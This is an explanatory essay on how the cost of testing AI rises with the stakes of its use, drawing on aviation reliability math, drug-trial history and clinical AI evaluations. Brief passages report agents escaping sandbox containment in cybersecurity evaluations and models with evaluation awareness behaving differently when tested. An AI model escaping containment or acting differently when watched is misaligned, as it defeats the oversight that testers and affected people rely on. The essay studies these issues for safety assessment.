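# The rising cost of testing AI safely as the stakes of its use grow

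## Why testing costs more when failures do more harm

Before people depend on an AI system, safety testers try to learn how often it fails. They give it tasks, count the failures and infer from the count how it will behave in ordinary use. A structured test of this kind is usually called an evaluation. The amount of testing needed depends on the stakes, meaning the harm that one failure can cause in the setting where people use the system. A chatbot that recommends a dull film wastes someone's evening. An AI agent (a model that takes a series of actions with tools, such as running code or browsing, to finish a task) can wipe a company's database, and a model that steers a car can kill a pedestrian. Because the harms differ so much, a failure rate of one in a thousand is good for film recommendations but dreadful for braking.

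The US aviation regulator has put numbers on this since 1982. Under the FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, its current guidance on the safety of aircraft systems, a fault that slightly raises the crew's workload may occur about once in a thousand flight hours. A fault that would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft, may occur about once in a billion hours at most. Showing that a system meets the stricter limit is far more expensive, and the expense has at least five parts:

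- Running the test. This covers computing time, staff, and somebody to decide whether each output counts as a failure. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) describes the cost and time of this judging as a major bottleneck, and notes that audits often rest on only 10 to 50 cases.
- The number of trials. Rare failures take many tries to show up.
- Realism, or how closely the test matches the conditions of actual use. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that realistic evaluations are often slow and costly, especially when they need many qualified participants or a lot of computing power.
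- The harm the test itself may do. Once a test involves real patients or real bank accounts, its failures hurt somebody, and the tester has to pay for supervision and compensation.
- Delay. A long test keeps a useful system from the people it would help, and the developer may have replaced the model before the results come in.

Higher stakes raise four of the five costs of testing, though they may not change the fifth, the price of a single run. How much the four rise depends a lot on where the test takes place.

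A simulation runs the system in an artificial copy of its setting, where failures harm nobody. Simulations are cheap to repeat, but they are only as informative as the copy is accurate. A technical sandbox is an isolated computing environment that should keep the system's actions from affecting anything outside it, so that an agent can run real code without touching real networks. In a staged rollout, the developer releases the system to a small or restricted group and widens access as evidence of safety accumulates. A live trial takes place in real conditions, where failures can affect real people or systems.

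A regulatory sandbox is a legal arrangement in which a public authority lets a firm try out a product under supervision and adapted rules. Under the EU AI Act's definition (European Commission, *Article 3*), a sandbox runs for a limited time under an agreed plan and may include testing in real-world conditions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that some problems, such as an agent's reliance on outdated information, may appear only in real use, so testers cannot do everything in simulation.

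### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose a system fails on any given trial with probability p, and that the trials are independent of one another. The chance that it gets through n trials without a single failure is (1 − p)^n. A tester who wants to rule out a failure rate of p picks n large enough that a system with that rate would come through clean only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so np ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n. If n independent trials produce no failure, the failure rate is therefore below about 3/n with 95% confidence, a result known as the rule of three. For example, 300 trials without a failure put the rate below about 1%. A tester who wants 99% confidence replaces the 3 with 4.6.

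The rule turns a target rate into a number of trials. The stakes supply the target. Let H be the harm of one failure and r the expected harm per use that people are willing to tolerate. Expected harm per use is the failure rate times H, so the highest allowed rate is p = r/H. Putting that into the rule of three gives

n = 3/p = 3H/r

With r fixed, the number of trials grows in proportion to the harm. In the table, r is $1 per use and each trial costs $10.

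| Harm of one failure (H) | Allowed failure rate (p) | Clean trials needed (n) | Cost of running them |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $30,000 |
| $1 million | 1 in a million | 3 million | $30 million |
| $1 billion | 1 in a billion | 3 billion | $30 billion |

The expected harm people tolerate, r, need not stay fixed as H rises. If they tolerate less expected harm from disasters than from small losses, r falls as H rises, and the number of tests needed grows faster than the harm. If a high-stakes use also brings large benefits, people may accept a larger r, which reduces the number of tests needed. Whether the total cost of testing grows faster than AI capability is a separate question.

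These figures are also a minimum, because they assume a test that allows no failures. A system that fails at half the allowed rate is safe enough, yet it has only a 22% chance of completing all n trials without a failure. To have a 95% chance of passing, its failure rate must be nearly sixty times lower than the limit. A developer can avoid this by agreeing beforehand to permit some failures and running a longer test. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) considers a system whose true failure rate is about half the limit, and controls both the chance of passing a bad system and the chance of rejecting a good one. Holding both errors to 5% takes roughly 31/p trials, about ten times the rule-of-three figure.

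The audits of 10 to 50 cases are small compared with these numbers. Even if an auditor drew 50 cases at random and found nothing wrong, the failure rate could still be as high as 6%. Auditors mostly follow hunches instead of drawing at random, and they stop when they have seen enough. That is a sensible way to find faults, but the results are a poor basis for a simple bound on how often faults occur.

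### When the trials are live

A failure in a live trial harms someone, and the calculations so far leave out the cost of that harm. If the true failure rate equals the limit, n trials produce np = 3 expected failures. The expected damage is then 3H, or $3,000 in the table's top row and $3 million in the middle row, on top of the cost of running the trials.

In the middle row the damage is only a tenth of the running bill, but the developer pays that bill, while the damage can fall on patients or passers-by who get nothing from the test. H may also be a death, which no payment can make up for. And 3H is the figure for a system that just meets the standard, which nobody can be sure of before the test. If the system falls short, the expected damage is higher.

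Stopping at the first failure limits the damage to about one H, provided that the failure is noticeable at once and cannot spread. The developer then repairs the system and restarts the count from zero. When H is small, this is ordinary debugging. When one failure means a crashed aircraft, the test causes the accident it was supposed to prevent. For driverless cars, the trials are miles driven on public roads, so other road users share the risk. To avoid such harm, testers turn to simulations and sandboxes, but these are less realistic, and sandboxes can leak. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites cybersecurity evaluations in which agents got past their containment and affected real systems.

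### What the count takes for granted

The rule of three applies only when trials are independent, test conditions represent actual use, and the system stays the same. All three requirements are hard to meet with AI systems.

Copies of one model share the same weights and so the same blind spots, which makes their failures unlikely to be independent. Pan and colleagues report experiments in which agents built on the same model tended strongly to fail together. A thousand trials on near-identical tasks may therefore provide much less information than a thousand independent trials, and a failure that occurs in use can appear everywhere on the same day.

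Models' answers are also partly random, so a single harmless answer reveals little about the next ten thousand. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of five safety-trained models on 313 harmful requests, with no tricks to get round the training. When Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, answered each request once, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of them. After 10,000 answers per request, 74% of the requests had drawn at least one harmful response. The paper also found that innocent rewording of a request could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude, so a fixed list of test questions may not represent what users type. Tests can also be unrepresentative because a model with evaluation awareness, the ability to tell that it is being tested, may behave differently in the test than it does afterwards.

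The system also rarely stays the same, because developers update models, rewrite instructions and connect new tools. Pan and colleagues argue that evidence about a system holds only for the exact configuration tested, and that any change to the model, its instructions or its tools calls for retesting the affected parts. So a developer may have to pay to repeat many of the n tests for each new version. If the system changes itself as it learns from experience, it is unclear when one version ends and the next begins.

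### The point where testing runs out

Software engineers faced this problem decades before people worried about language models. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers a flight computer that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, one copy would run for an average of about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still mean an average wait of 114 years for the first failure, and one failure is too few to estimate the failure rate with confidence.

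They then considered ways around this result. One is to fix bugs, plot how the failure rate falls, and project the trend forward. In one program, the rate dropped from 98% of inputs after the first fix to under 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend held, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last of these would take about 340,000 years of running the program to find.

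Another way to try to avoid this testing is redundancy, in which three teams write the same program separately and the computer takes a majority vote. If each version fails once in a million inputs and the failures are independent, at least two will fail together about three times in a trillion. But in the best-known experiment on the question, which used 27 versions and a million inputs, shared failures were far more common than independence would predict. Butler and Finelli pointed out that establishing independence at the required level would take the same impossible amount of testing. The case for independence is even weaker when several copies of one AI model check each other, since nobody tried to make the copies different.

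They found one exception. If a system handles one input a month and a tester can check each input in a tenth of a second, testing takes 16 days instead of 114 years or more. Testing flight control can't be shortened this way, because it handles ten or more inputs a second. Testing an AI system that makes rare, weighty decisions might be, if a simulation can pose the decisions quickly and something can grade the answers just as quickly, though the grading is often harder.

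Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by a different argument. If an observer with no prior opinion of a program watches it run for some time without failure, the odds are even that it will run for the same length of time again before it fails. Such an observer would have to watch a billion failure-free hours to have even odds of a billion more. A shorter test is enough only for someone who already had strong grounds for trusting the program, and that person's confidence then rests mostly on those grounds rather than on the test. Fixing a fault doesn't remove the need for long testing, because the fix can introduce a new fault, possibly a worse one, and only another long run without failure can show that it hasn't.

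Newer statistical methods get more information from each trial. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling: they steer a model towards harmful answers, sample from this unsafe version, and then weight each answer by how likely the original model was to give it. This matched the estimates from brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, alter the model's weights instead, and report an average gain of over 800-fold for events rarer than one in 10 million. That gain would cut the table's $30 million to under $40,000. However, it comes from tests on artificial events in small models, the larger of which has about 2.6 billion parameters. Both methods also measure only how often a model misbehaves on a given request, and don't predict which requests it will receive.

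*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) addresses that gap. Typical evaluations use hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models answer billions a day. The method measures how likely each test query is to produce a bad answer, tracks how the highest of these probabilities grow as the test gets larger, and extrapolates that growth to larger numbers of queries. When 900 queries were used to forecast the risk across 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. These forecasts are useful for deciding where to test more. However, the method assumes that test queries and real ones come from the same source. It also relies on extrapolation, so Butler and Finelli's warning about extending a trend from testable failure rates to untestable ones still applies.

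In 1993, Butler and Finelli saw two options, relaxing the requirement to a level that tests can reach or giving up on measuring reliability by experiment, and they liked neither. In *Design for Validation*, Johnson and Butler, from the same NASA centre, favoured mathematical proof, with the system designed from the start to be simple enough for proof to be practical. Littlewood and Strigini recommended simple designs, small changes to trusted ones, and separate safety mechanisms that don't depend on the main software. They also suggested arranging the software's surroundings so that it doesn't need to be ultra-reliable, though they warned that it is hard to model what a computer failure would do in a complex setting. They cited British nuclear guidelines under which a plant's designers could never assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so other safeguards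 had to provide the remaining reliability. In the formula, a safeguard that catches the software's mistakes lowers H, which also lowers n. Testing for a failure rate of one in 10,000 takes 30,000 clean trials, which is feasible.

The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing of complex aircraft systems may be impossible or impractical, so it lets manufacturers rely on disciplined development and checking, with more rigour where a failure would be worse. It also requires that no single failure be catastrophic. Good practice probably helps make software reliable, but following it does not demonstrate a failure rate of one in a billion, and Littlewood and Strigini objected to certifying systems as though it did.

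In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back at their earlier message and thought it still held. Cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, but it was now uncertain whether the simulation, and the program that judges the test results, could be trusted. They also denied having set a fixed numerical limit on what tests can show, since the limit depends on the system and on how much failure-free running someone can afford. They suggested that, for some systems, regulators could accept a less strict requirement at the start of operation and openly treat this as a political decision about acceptable risk.

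## Drug trials: how testing on people became slow and expensive

Drug developers mostly can't replace a dangerous live test with a mathematical proof or a simulator, as aircraft engineers sometimes can, because nobody can model a human body well enough to predict what a new chemical will do to it. They eventually have to test the drug on people, so they do it in stages, starting with a few and adding more as the evidence builds up. Doctors, courts and regulators have spent about eighty years adding safeguards to this process, and economists have debated the cost for nearly as long.

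### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

A developer first tests a drug on cells and animals, looking for a useful effect and for the dose at which harm begins. In Phase I, researchers give the drug to a few dozen people, usually healthy volunteers, to learn what doses they can tolerate. In Phase II, they give it to patients to see whether it seems to work. In Phase III, they compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in a much larger group. They assign patients to the drug or the alternative at random and, where possible, keep both patients and doctors from knowing who is getting which. The regulator then reviews the results.

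Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues (2024), in *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US*, worked out averages for each phase from trial registries, FDA records and the contracts that companies sign with trial sites:

| Phase | People per trial | Trials per drug | Cost per person | Length | Drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 51 | 2 | $81,000 | 28 months | 60% |
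| II | 235 | 2 | $59,000 | 34 months | 36% |
| III | 630 | 3 | $53,000 | 38 months | 66% |
| IV (after approval) | 708 | 2 | $35,000 | 37 months | – |

The phases overlap, so an average drug takes about seven years from its first human trial to approval. Only about one in eight drugs that enter phase I is approved.

Developers estimate the first human dose by taking the highest dose that did animals no harm, converting it to human scale and usually dividing by at least ten. Then they raise it in small steps. Under a common rule for cancer drugs, the 3+3 design, doctors give three patients the same dose. If none has a serious toxic reaction, the next three patients get a higher dose. If one does, three more patients get the same dose, and the doctors go higher only if none of them has one. If two or more patients react at a dose, the doctors stop raising it. The rule is crude, because at a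 dose that seriously harms half the people who take it, doctors would still move up about 17% of the time.

The time between dosing one volunteer and the next also matters. In London in 2006, researchers gave an antibody called TGN1412 to six healthy men, minutes apart, at one five-hundredth of the dose that had looked safe in animals. All six suffered multiple organ failure but survived. If the researchers had waited a few hours after treating the first man, the other five would not have been harmed. European regulators later advised developers to wait after dosing the first person before dosing anyone else.

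In larger trials, an independent committee reviews the results as they come in, while the doctors and the company usually don't see them. The committee can recommend stopping if the drug does harm, if it works so well that withholding it from the comparison group would be wrong, or if the trial has little chance of showing anything. But repeated checks make false positives more likely. Someone who checks the data five times and stops at the first result that passes the usual 5% test will declare a useless drug effective about 14% of the time. Committees therefore require much stronger evidence at early checks, often a result that chance alone would produce in fewer than one in a thousand trials.

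Testing continues after approval because trials are too small to detect rare side effects. Three phase III trials of 630 patients each include about 1,900 people, perhaps half of whom take the new drug. If none of those 950 has a particular side effect, the rule of three gives an upper limit on its rate of about 1 in 300. A reaction that kills one patient in 10,000 would probably escape notice. Ruling it out in advance would take 30,000 people on the drug, at a cost of about $1.6 billion at phase III prices. Regulators instead approve the drug and keep monitoring it through doctors' reports, health records and phase IV trials, so the first patients to use it are partly test subjects.

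### Where the safeguards came from

Danzon and Keuffel (2014), in *Regulation of the Pharmaceutical-Biotechnology Industry*, trace the American rules on selling drugs. In 1906 Congress banned false claims on labels but did not ask manufacturers for evidence. From 1938 they had to show that a new drug was safe. (The year before, a medicine dissolved in a poisonous solvent had killed more than 100 people.)

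Protection for people in trials began in 1947, when American judges at Nuremberg convicted Nazi doctors who had frozen, infected and poisoned concentration camp prisoners in the name of research. Their judgment included ten principles for experiments on humans, now known as the Nuremberg Code. The first requires the subject's voluntary consent. Others require prior work on animals, risks in proportion to the importance of the problem, and the subject's freedom to quit. No agency enforced the code, and many doctors elsewhere assumed it applied only to Nazis.

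Thalidomide, a sedative that many women took for morning sickness, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, most of them in Europe. It never went on general sale in the US, because the FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking for better safety data. Congress responded with the 1962 Kefauver-Harris amendments, which required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, usually with randomised, blinded trials. The amendments also gave the FDA control over trials and ended automatic approval when the agency missed a deadline. Doctors running trials had to get consent, with some exceptions.

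Requiring proof of effectiveness would not have kept thalidomide off the market, because it was an effective sedative. The hearings that led to the law began over the price and advertising of drugs of doubtful value, and the thalidomide scandal added pressure to address safety. Over time, trials came to test both effectiveness and safety. Danzon and Keuffel point out that phase III trials, which began as tests of whether a drug worked, have grown larger and longer to detect rare harms and harms that build up over years of treatment.

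In 1964 the World Medical Association, a federation of national doctors' bodies, adopted its own code, the Declaration of Helsinki. The 1975 revision added review of every study plan by an independent committee. By then, a syphilis study had shown Americans that doctors' good intentions were not enough. From 1932 the US Public Health Service observed the disease in about 400 Black men around Tuskegee, Alabama, without ever telling them their diagnosis, and it withheld penicillin after that became the standard cure. The press exposed the study in 1972, and two years later Congress made review by an ethics board compulsory for federally funded research on people. A board reads the plan before anyone enrols and judges whether the risks are reasonable. It also checks the arrangements for informed consent, which means that volunteers learn what could happen to them, agree freely and may leave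 at any time.

### What one new drug costs

The best-known estimate of the cost of developing an approved drug is about $2.6 billion. DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen (2016), in *Innovation in the pharmaceutical industry*, surveyed ten drug companies about 106 randomly chosen drugs and included the cost of failed drugs in the cost of those that won approval. Actual spending came to $1.4 billion per approved drug. The rest is the cost of capital, the return that investors could have earned elsewhere while their money was tied up. At the study's rate of 10.5% a year, a dollar spent ten years before approval counts as $2.71.

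NCPA's *Drug Research and Its Discontents*, a think-tank post, lists the standard complaints about this estimate: the data are secret, the industry helps fund the research group, and the figure ignores tax breaks and treats the cost of capital as a real expense. Public Citizen's *Pharmaceutical Research Costs* emphasizes the last point, since capital accounts for $1.2 billion of the total. The secrecy is a serious problem because outsiders can't check the figures. The objection to capital costs is weaker. Investors give something up when they wait a decade for a return, and an estimate of what slow testing costs should include that loss, though the right interest rate is debatable.

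Wouters, McKee and Luyten (2020) used what companies report to investors instead of secret data. They took the reported spending on each drug, used typical success rates to add the cost of failures, and applied the same 10.5%, as Wouters, Berenbrok and colleagues (2022) explain in *Association of Research and Development Investments With Treatment Costs for New Drugs*. Only 63 of the 355 drugs approved between 2009 and 2018 had usable figures. The median cost was $985 million and the mean $1.34 billion, according to the summary in *Rewiring Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)*. The companies were mostly small or mid-sized, and *R&D Costs of New Medicines* adds that the sample had too many drugs for rare diseases and too many with accelerated approval. Such drugs may well be cheaper to test, so the sample probably understates what a large company spends.

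Estimates also depend on whether they report the mean or the median. For 38 drugs approved in 2019, *Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development* (2025) puts the median at $708 million and the mean at $1.31 billion, because a few drugs cost far more than the rest. At the top of the range, *Analysis of pharma R&D productivity* (Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues, 2023) arrives at $6.16 billion per drug by dividing the research budgets of 16 large companies over 20 years by the 251 drugs they launched, but those budgets include some trials on drugs already on sale and a good deal of overhead.

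Sertkaya and colleagues built their estimate from the bottom up, from the price of each patient. They also show where the money goes:

| | Spending on the successful drug | With failures | With failures and capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per approved drug | $173 million | $516 million | $879 million |
| Laboratory and animal work | 7% | 27% | 40% |
| Trials, phases I to III | 68% | 61% | 53% |
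| FDA review | 2% | 5% | 3% |
| Trials after approval | 24% | 8% | 4% |

Testing on people before approval accounts for between half and two-thirds of development spending, depending on what one counts. This share is uncertain because data on laboratory and animal spending are scarce. Sertkaya and colleagues assumed that such spending equals 44.6% of clinical spending, a ratio they took from DiMasi's study. *Research and development investments for biologics independently developed by US biotechnology startups*, which covers 2017 to 2023, similarly reports that a median of 83% of the investment fell during the clinical trial years.

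In the top row of the table, spending on the drug that succeeds makes up only a fifth of the $879 million. Failed drugs account for roughly another 40%, and the cost of waiting makes up the rest. Cheaper trials, faster trials, or a better way of spotting hopeless drugs before they reach patients would all help.

### Eroom's law

In 2012 Jack Scannell, a drug-industry analyst, and three colleagues reported that the number of new drugs approved in the US per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950. They named the trend Eroom's law, spelling "Moore" backwards, after Moore's law, the steady doubling of transistors on a computer chip. In a later essay, *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, Scannell puts the total fall by 2010 at roughly a hundredfold. Over the same years DNA sequencing, chemical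 screening and computing became vastly cheaper.

The 2012 paper proposed four main causes. Regulators had become more cautious after each scandal and seldom relaxed. New drugs had to beat a steadily improving set of existing drugs. Companies had added staff and spending without much thought about the return. They had also relied too heavily on screening huge numbers of molecules against single biological targets.

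Caution is the obvious possible reason that fewer new drugs appeared in the US after the 1962 amendments. *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, a 1970s study by Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, counted 233 new drugs in the five years before the amendments, 93 in the next five and 76 in the five after that. The drop was not mainly in useless drugs. The economist Sam Peltzman had checked expert ratings and found that under 10% of new drugs were ineffective, both before and after the law.

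Peltzman used the demand for medicines before 1962 to predict how many new drugs would have appeared without the amendments, and blamed the amendments for the entire shortfall. Grabowski and colleagues objected that the shortfall would also include the effects of everything else that changed at the time. The easy discoveries might have run out. Thalidomide had frightened doctors and companies, who would have been more careful whatever the law. Toxicology had improved, so companies would have run more tests anyway.

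To separate these effects, they compared the US with Britain, which had similar companies but a very different regulatory system. Costs rose there too, but by less. They estimated that regulation alone roughly doubled the cost of a new drug in the US. By one estimate they cite, development costs per drug rose almost tenfold between 1962 and 1972, from $1.2 million to $11.5 million, so a doubling leaves most of the increase unexplained. A hundredfold fall would take six or seven doublings. According to Danzon and Keuffel, the 1962 rules still largely apply, so a series of equally drastic laws can't account for the other five or six.

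Better existing drugs can make trials more expensive without any change in the rules. To detect a difference δ between two treatments, when patients' results vary with standard deviation σ, a standard trial needs about

n = 16σ²/δ²

patients in each group. Suppose blood pressure readings vary by 10 points and a new drug lowers pressure by 10 points compared with nothing. Then 16 patients per group are enough. If a good drug already exists and the new one improves on it by 2 points, the trial needs 400 per group. Halving the advantage quadruples the trial.

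Scannell gives most weight to this stock of old drugs. When a patent expires, the drug's price often falls to around a tenth of the branded price, and cheap generics now fill over 90% of US prescriptions, up from about a third in 1994. Companies therefore move to diseases that nobody has managed to treat, such as advanced Alzheimer's. Animal and laboratory models predict human results worst for these diseases. The better models have already led to good drugs, so companies now have little use for them. Companies are left testing weak candidates on patients, which fits the finding that nearly two-thirds of drugs entering phase II never reach phase III.

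Regulation probably explains a substantial but minor part of the decline, and poor prediction and strong competition explain more. We can't separate the causes precisely because they affect each other. Regulators and patients reasonably accept less risk from a new drug when a safe one is already available. In the formula n = 3H/r, a good existing drug lowers r, the expected harm people will tolerate. Scannell also concedes that some of the lost efficiency came from doctors in the 1950s and 1960s experimenting on patients in ways that may have been very productive but would horrify people today.

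Since about 2010 the trend has broken. US approvals have roughly doubled from the earlier 20 to 30 a year, and Scannell describes a modest rise in approvals per dollar. In *The endless frontier?*, Pammolli, Righetto and colleagues (2020) followed about 50,000 projects and found that failure rates fell after 2010. The rates stayed above 1990s levels, however, and the fall in phase III was not statistically significant. Part of the improvement comes from genetics, which helps companies match a drug to the patients whose disease it can treat. Many of those diseases are rare, so each new drug now helps fewer people. Since 1983 the US government has encouraged rare-disease drugs by offering tax credits for trials and seven years of market exclusivity.

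Some economists doubt that productivity was still declining. Durvasula, Eyuboglu and Ritzwoller (2024), in *Counting Clinical Trials*, used language models to sort medical papers and identified about 150,000 that report drug trials from 2010 to 2022. The number per year was stable. Earlier researchers had found a sharp rise because their keyword searches also picked up reviews and other papers about trials. The stable count removes one piece of evidence for a continuing decline, but the study did not measure spending.

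The steep fall has stopped, but trials are still slow and expensive. Deloitte's *Sixteen Years of Watching the Needle Move* reports that large companies' cost of bringing a late-stage drug to market rose from $1.19 billion in 2010 to $2.67 billion in 2025. Expected returns recovered to 7.0% in 2025, but would have been 2.9% without the GLP-1 drugs for obesity and diabetes. *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) reports that development times in 2025 were back at their longest of the past decade, while success rates held steady.

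### Cheaper trials with the same safeguards

In an ordinary trial, researchers set the number of patients and the treatments at the start and keep them the same to the end. In an adaptive trial, they must decide before the data arrive how they will respond to early results. They may drop a dose that isn't working, enrol more patients if the outcome is unclear, or assign more of the new patients to the treatment that seems to be working best. This saves time and spares patients from inferior treatments. Statisticians usually simulate the trial thousands of times to check that the flexibility doesn't produce too many false successes.

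A platform trial tests several drugs at once against a shared comparison group, and drugs can join or leave while it runs. With 1,000 patients per group, testing five drugs takes 10,000 patients if each drug has a separate trial with its own comparison group, but 6,000 in a platform trial. Researchers also have to set up the hospitals, forms and ethics approvals only once.

The UK's RECOVERY trial shows how much this can achieve. Researchers at Oxford enrolled the first Covid-19 patient on 19 March 2020, nine days after drafting the plan, and over 170 hospitals joined. Staff entered a few details on a website, which randomly assigned each patient to usual care alone or usual care plus one of several drugs. The main outcome was death within 28 days, which researchers could mostly get from existing health records. An independent committee monitored the data.

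Within about a hundred days, the trial had settled whether three Covid treatments worked. Among patients given dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, 22.9% died, compared with 25.7% of those given usual care. Among patients on ventilators, 29.3% died with dexamethasone and 41.4% with usual care. Hydroxychloroquine, which doctors around the world were already prescribing, did not help, with 27.0% dying compared with 25.0% under usual care. The HIV drug combination lopinavir-ritonavir did not help either. The three comparisons used 4,321, 3,155 and 3,424 usual-care patients. In RECOVERY these were largely the same people, whereas separate trials would have needed nearly 11,000.

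RECOVERY still protected its patients. An ethics committee approved the plan, though faster than usual, and patients consented on a short form, or a representative decided for those who were too ill. The savings came from less paperwork, a shared comparison group and a health service that could run the trial as part of normal care. RECOVERY also had advantages that most trials lack. Its first drugs had been in use for years, so their side effects were familiar. About a quarter of the patients died within a month, so a few thousand people were enough to show a difference. A trial of a new drug to prevent heart attacks over ten years could use the same short forms, but it would still take years to produce a result.

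Teslo argues in *Clinic-in-the-Loop* (2026) that small early trials should be easier to run because even their failures can improve the next drug. Her example is CAR-T therapy, in which doctors re-engineer a patient's immune cells to attack cancer. The first engineered cells killed tumours in the laboratory but did not last long in patients. Researchers tracked the cells in trials that usually had fewer than ten people, worked out that the cells lacked a second activation signal, and added it. A later trial treated children and young adults whose leukaemia had returned or resisted treatment, and 82% of them went into complete remission.

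Teslo complains that researchers running such trials often have to make the cells in facilities that meet mass-production standards, which can push the cost of treating a handful of patients into the millions. Australia allows more flexible manufacturing for small trials under strict oversight, at far lower cost. Teslo campaigns for cheaper trials, and one success story can't show how often small trials succeed. But the Australian approach makes sense because a manufacturing fault in a ten-person trial can harm only ten people, far fewer than a fault in a mass-produced treatment could.

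Human challenge trials reduce the number of participants needed the most, but they raise the hardest ethical questions. Researchers deliberately infect volunteers, usually after giving some of them a vaccine. An ordinary vaccine trial has to wait for people to become infected, so it needs many more participants. Pfizer's Covid vaccine trial enrolled about 43,500 people, and its main result rested on 170 cases. In a British challenge study in 2021, researchers put the virus into the noses of 36 healthy volunteers aged 18 to 29. About half became infected, and none fell seriously ill. But by the rule of three, seeing no serious illness in 36 people is consistent with a rate of up to 8%, so the main reason to think the risk was low was what doctors already knew about Covid in young people.

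Ethics boards generally allow challenge trials, in which volunteers are deliberately infected, only when the disease is mild or doctors have a reliable treatment. They also require quarantine to protect everyone else, because volunteers can't consent on behalf of the people they might infect. These restrictions limit what researchers learn, since a vaccine that protects healthy 25-year-olds may not protect older people. Challenge trials also can't find rare side effects. When the FDA approved the cholera vaccine Vaxchora in 2016, the main evidence that it worked came from a challenge trial with 197 volunteers, but the manufacturer still had to give it to more than 3,000 people to check that it was safe.

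## Trials of AI with people: hospitals and biology laboratories

Hospitals have often started using AI after far less testing than a new drug gets. A well-known example is a program that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat quickly. Epic, an American company whose software stores many hospitals' patient records, built the program from about 405,000 patient encounters and supplied it to hundreds of hospitals. The program updated each patient's risk score every 15 minutes and alerted staff when the score passed a threshold.

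Epic's sepsis prediction program had an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 in the company's own tests. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) checked the program against 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. The program missed 67% of the 2,552 sepsis cases, even though it raised alerts in 18% of all stays. About one in eight of the patients it flagged had sepsis. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of this version produced AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83.

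Epic had relied on internal validation, which means testing a program on records from the same hospitals that supplied its training data. This catches a program that has merely memorised its examples, but it can't reveal an error that the training and test records share. Hospital records contain many signs of what doctors already suspect, such as orders for blood tests and antibiotics. A program can score well on such records by picking out patients whose doctors already suspect sepsis.

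Kamran and colleagues (2024), also at Michigan, measured this effect in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. Epic's program had an AUC of 0.87 when they counted scores from the whole hospital stay. The AUC fell to 0.62 when they counted only scores from before a patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.53 when they counted only those from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, when a warning would have helped most.

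In November 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis program, which hospitals train on their own patients' data (*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*). In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, researchers tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems and found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92. Accuracy still varied a lot between institutions, and staff had to deal with many false alerts. The researchers advise each hospital to check the program on its own patients. This is sensible but expensive, because hundreds of hospitals would have to pay for much the same test.

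### From old records to randomised trials

The cheapest way to test a clinical AI system is to run it on past records, where the outcomes are already known. Testing thousands of cases may take an afternoon, and no patient is at risk. But old records can't show how doctors would have reacted to the output, or whether their patients would have done better.

In shadow mode, the system runs on current patients while nobody acts on its output. This keeps patients safe and tests the system with live data and ordinary users, but cases arrive only as fast as patients do. The *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026), from the MHRA, Britain's regulator of medicines and medical devices, describes tests of Tortus, a program that listens to consultations and writes the notes. Tortus had two safeguards, one to remove invented content and one to stop users from manipulating the program into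 doing things outside its role. Both worked in offline tests. In a shadow run, the filter for invented content still worked, but the other safeguard made no significant difference because clinicians weren't trying to manipulate the program.

Under supervised use, clinicians see the output and decide what to do with it, so bad advice can now reach a patient, but only if a clinician accepts it. Penda Health, a chain of 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, has tested how much protection this gives. Its tool, AI Consult, sends the clinician's notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which comments on them. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 visits from 2024 and found potentially harmful advice in 115 of them, or 7.8%. Clinicians followed that advice at least partly in 67 of the 115 visits and fully rejected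 it in only 42%. Follow-up reviews found no patient who had been harmed. The tool also removed or reduced a risk in the clinician's original notes in 118 visits.

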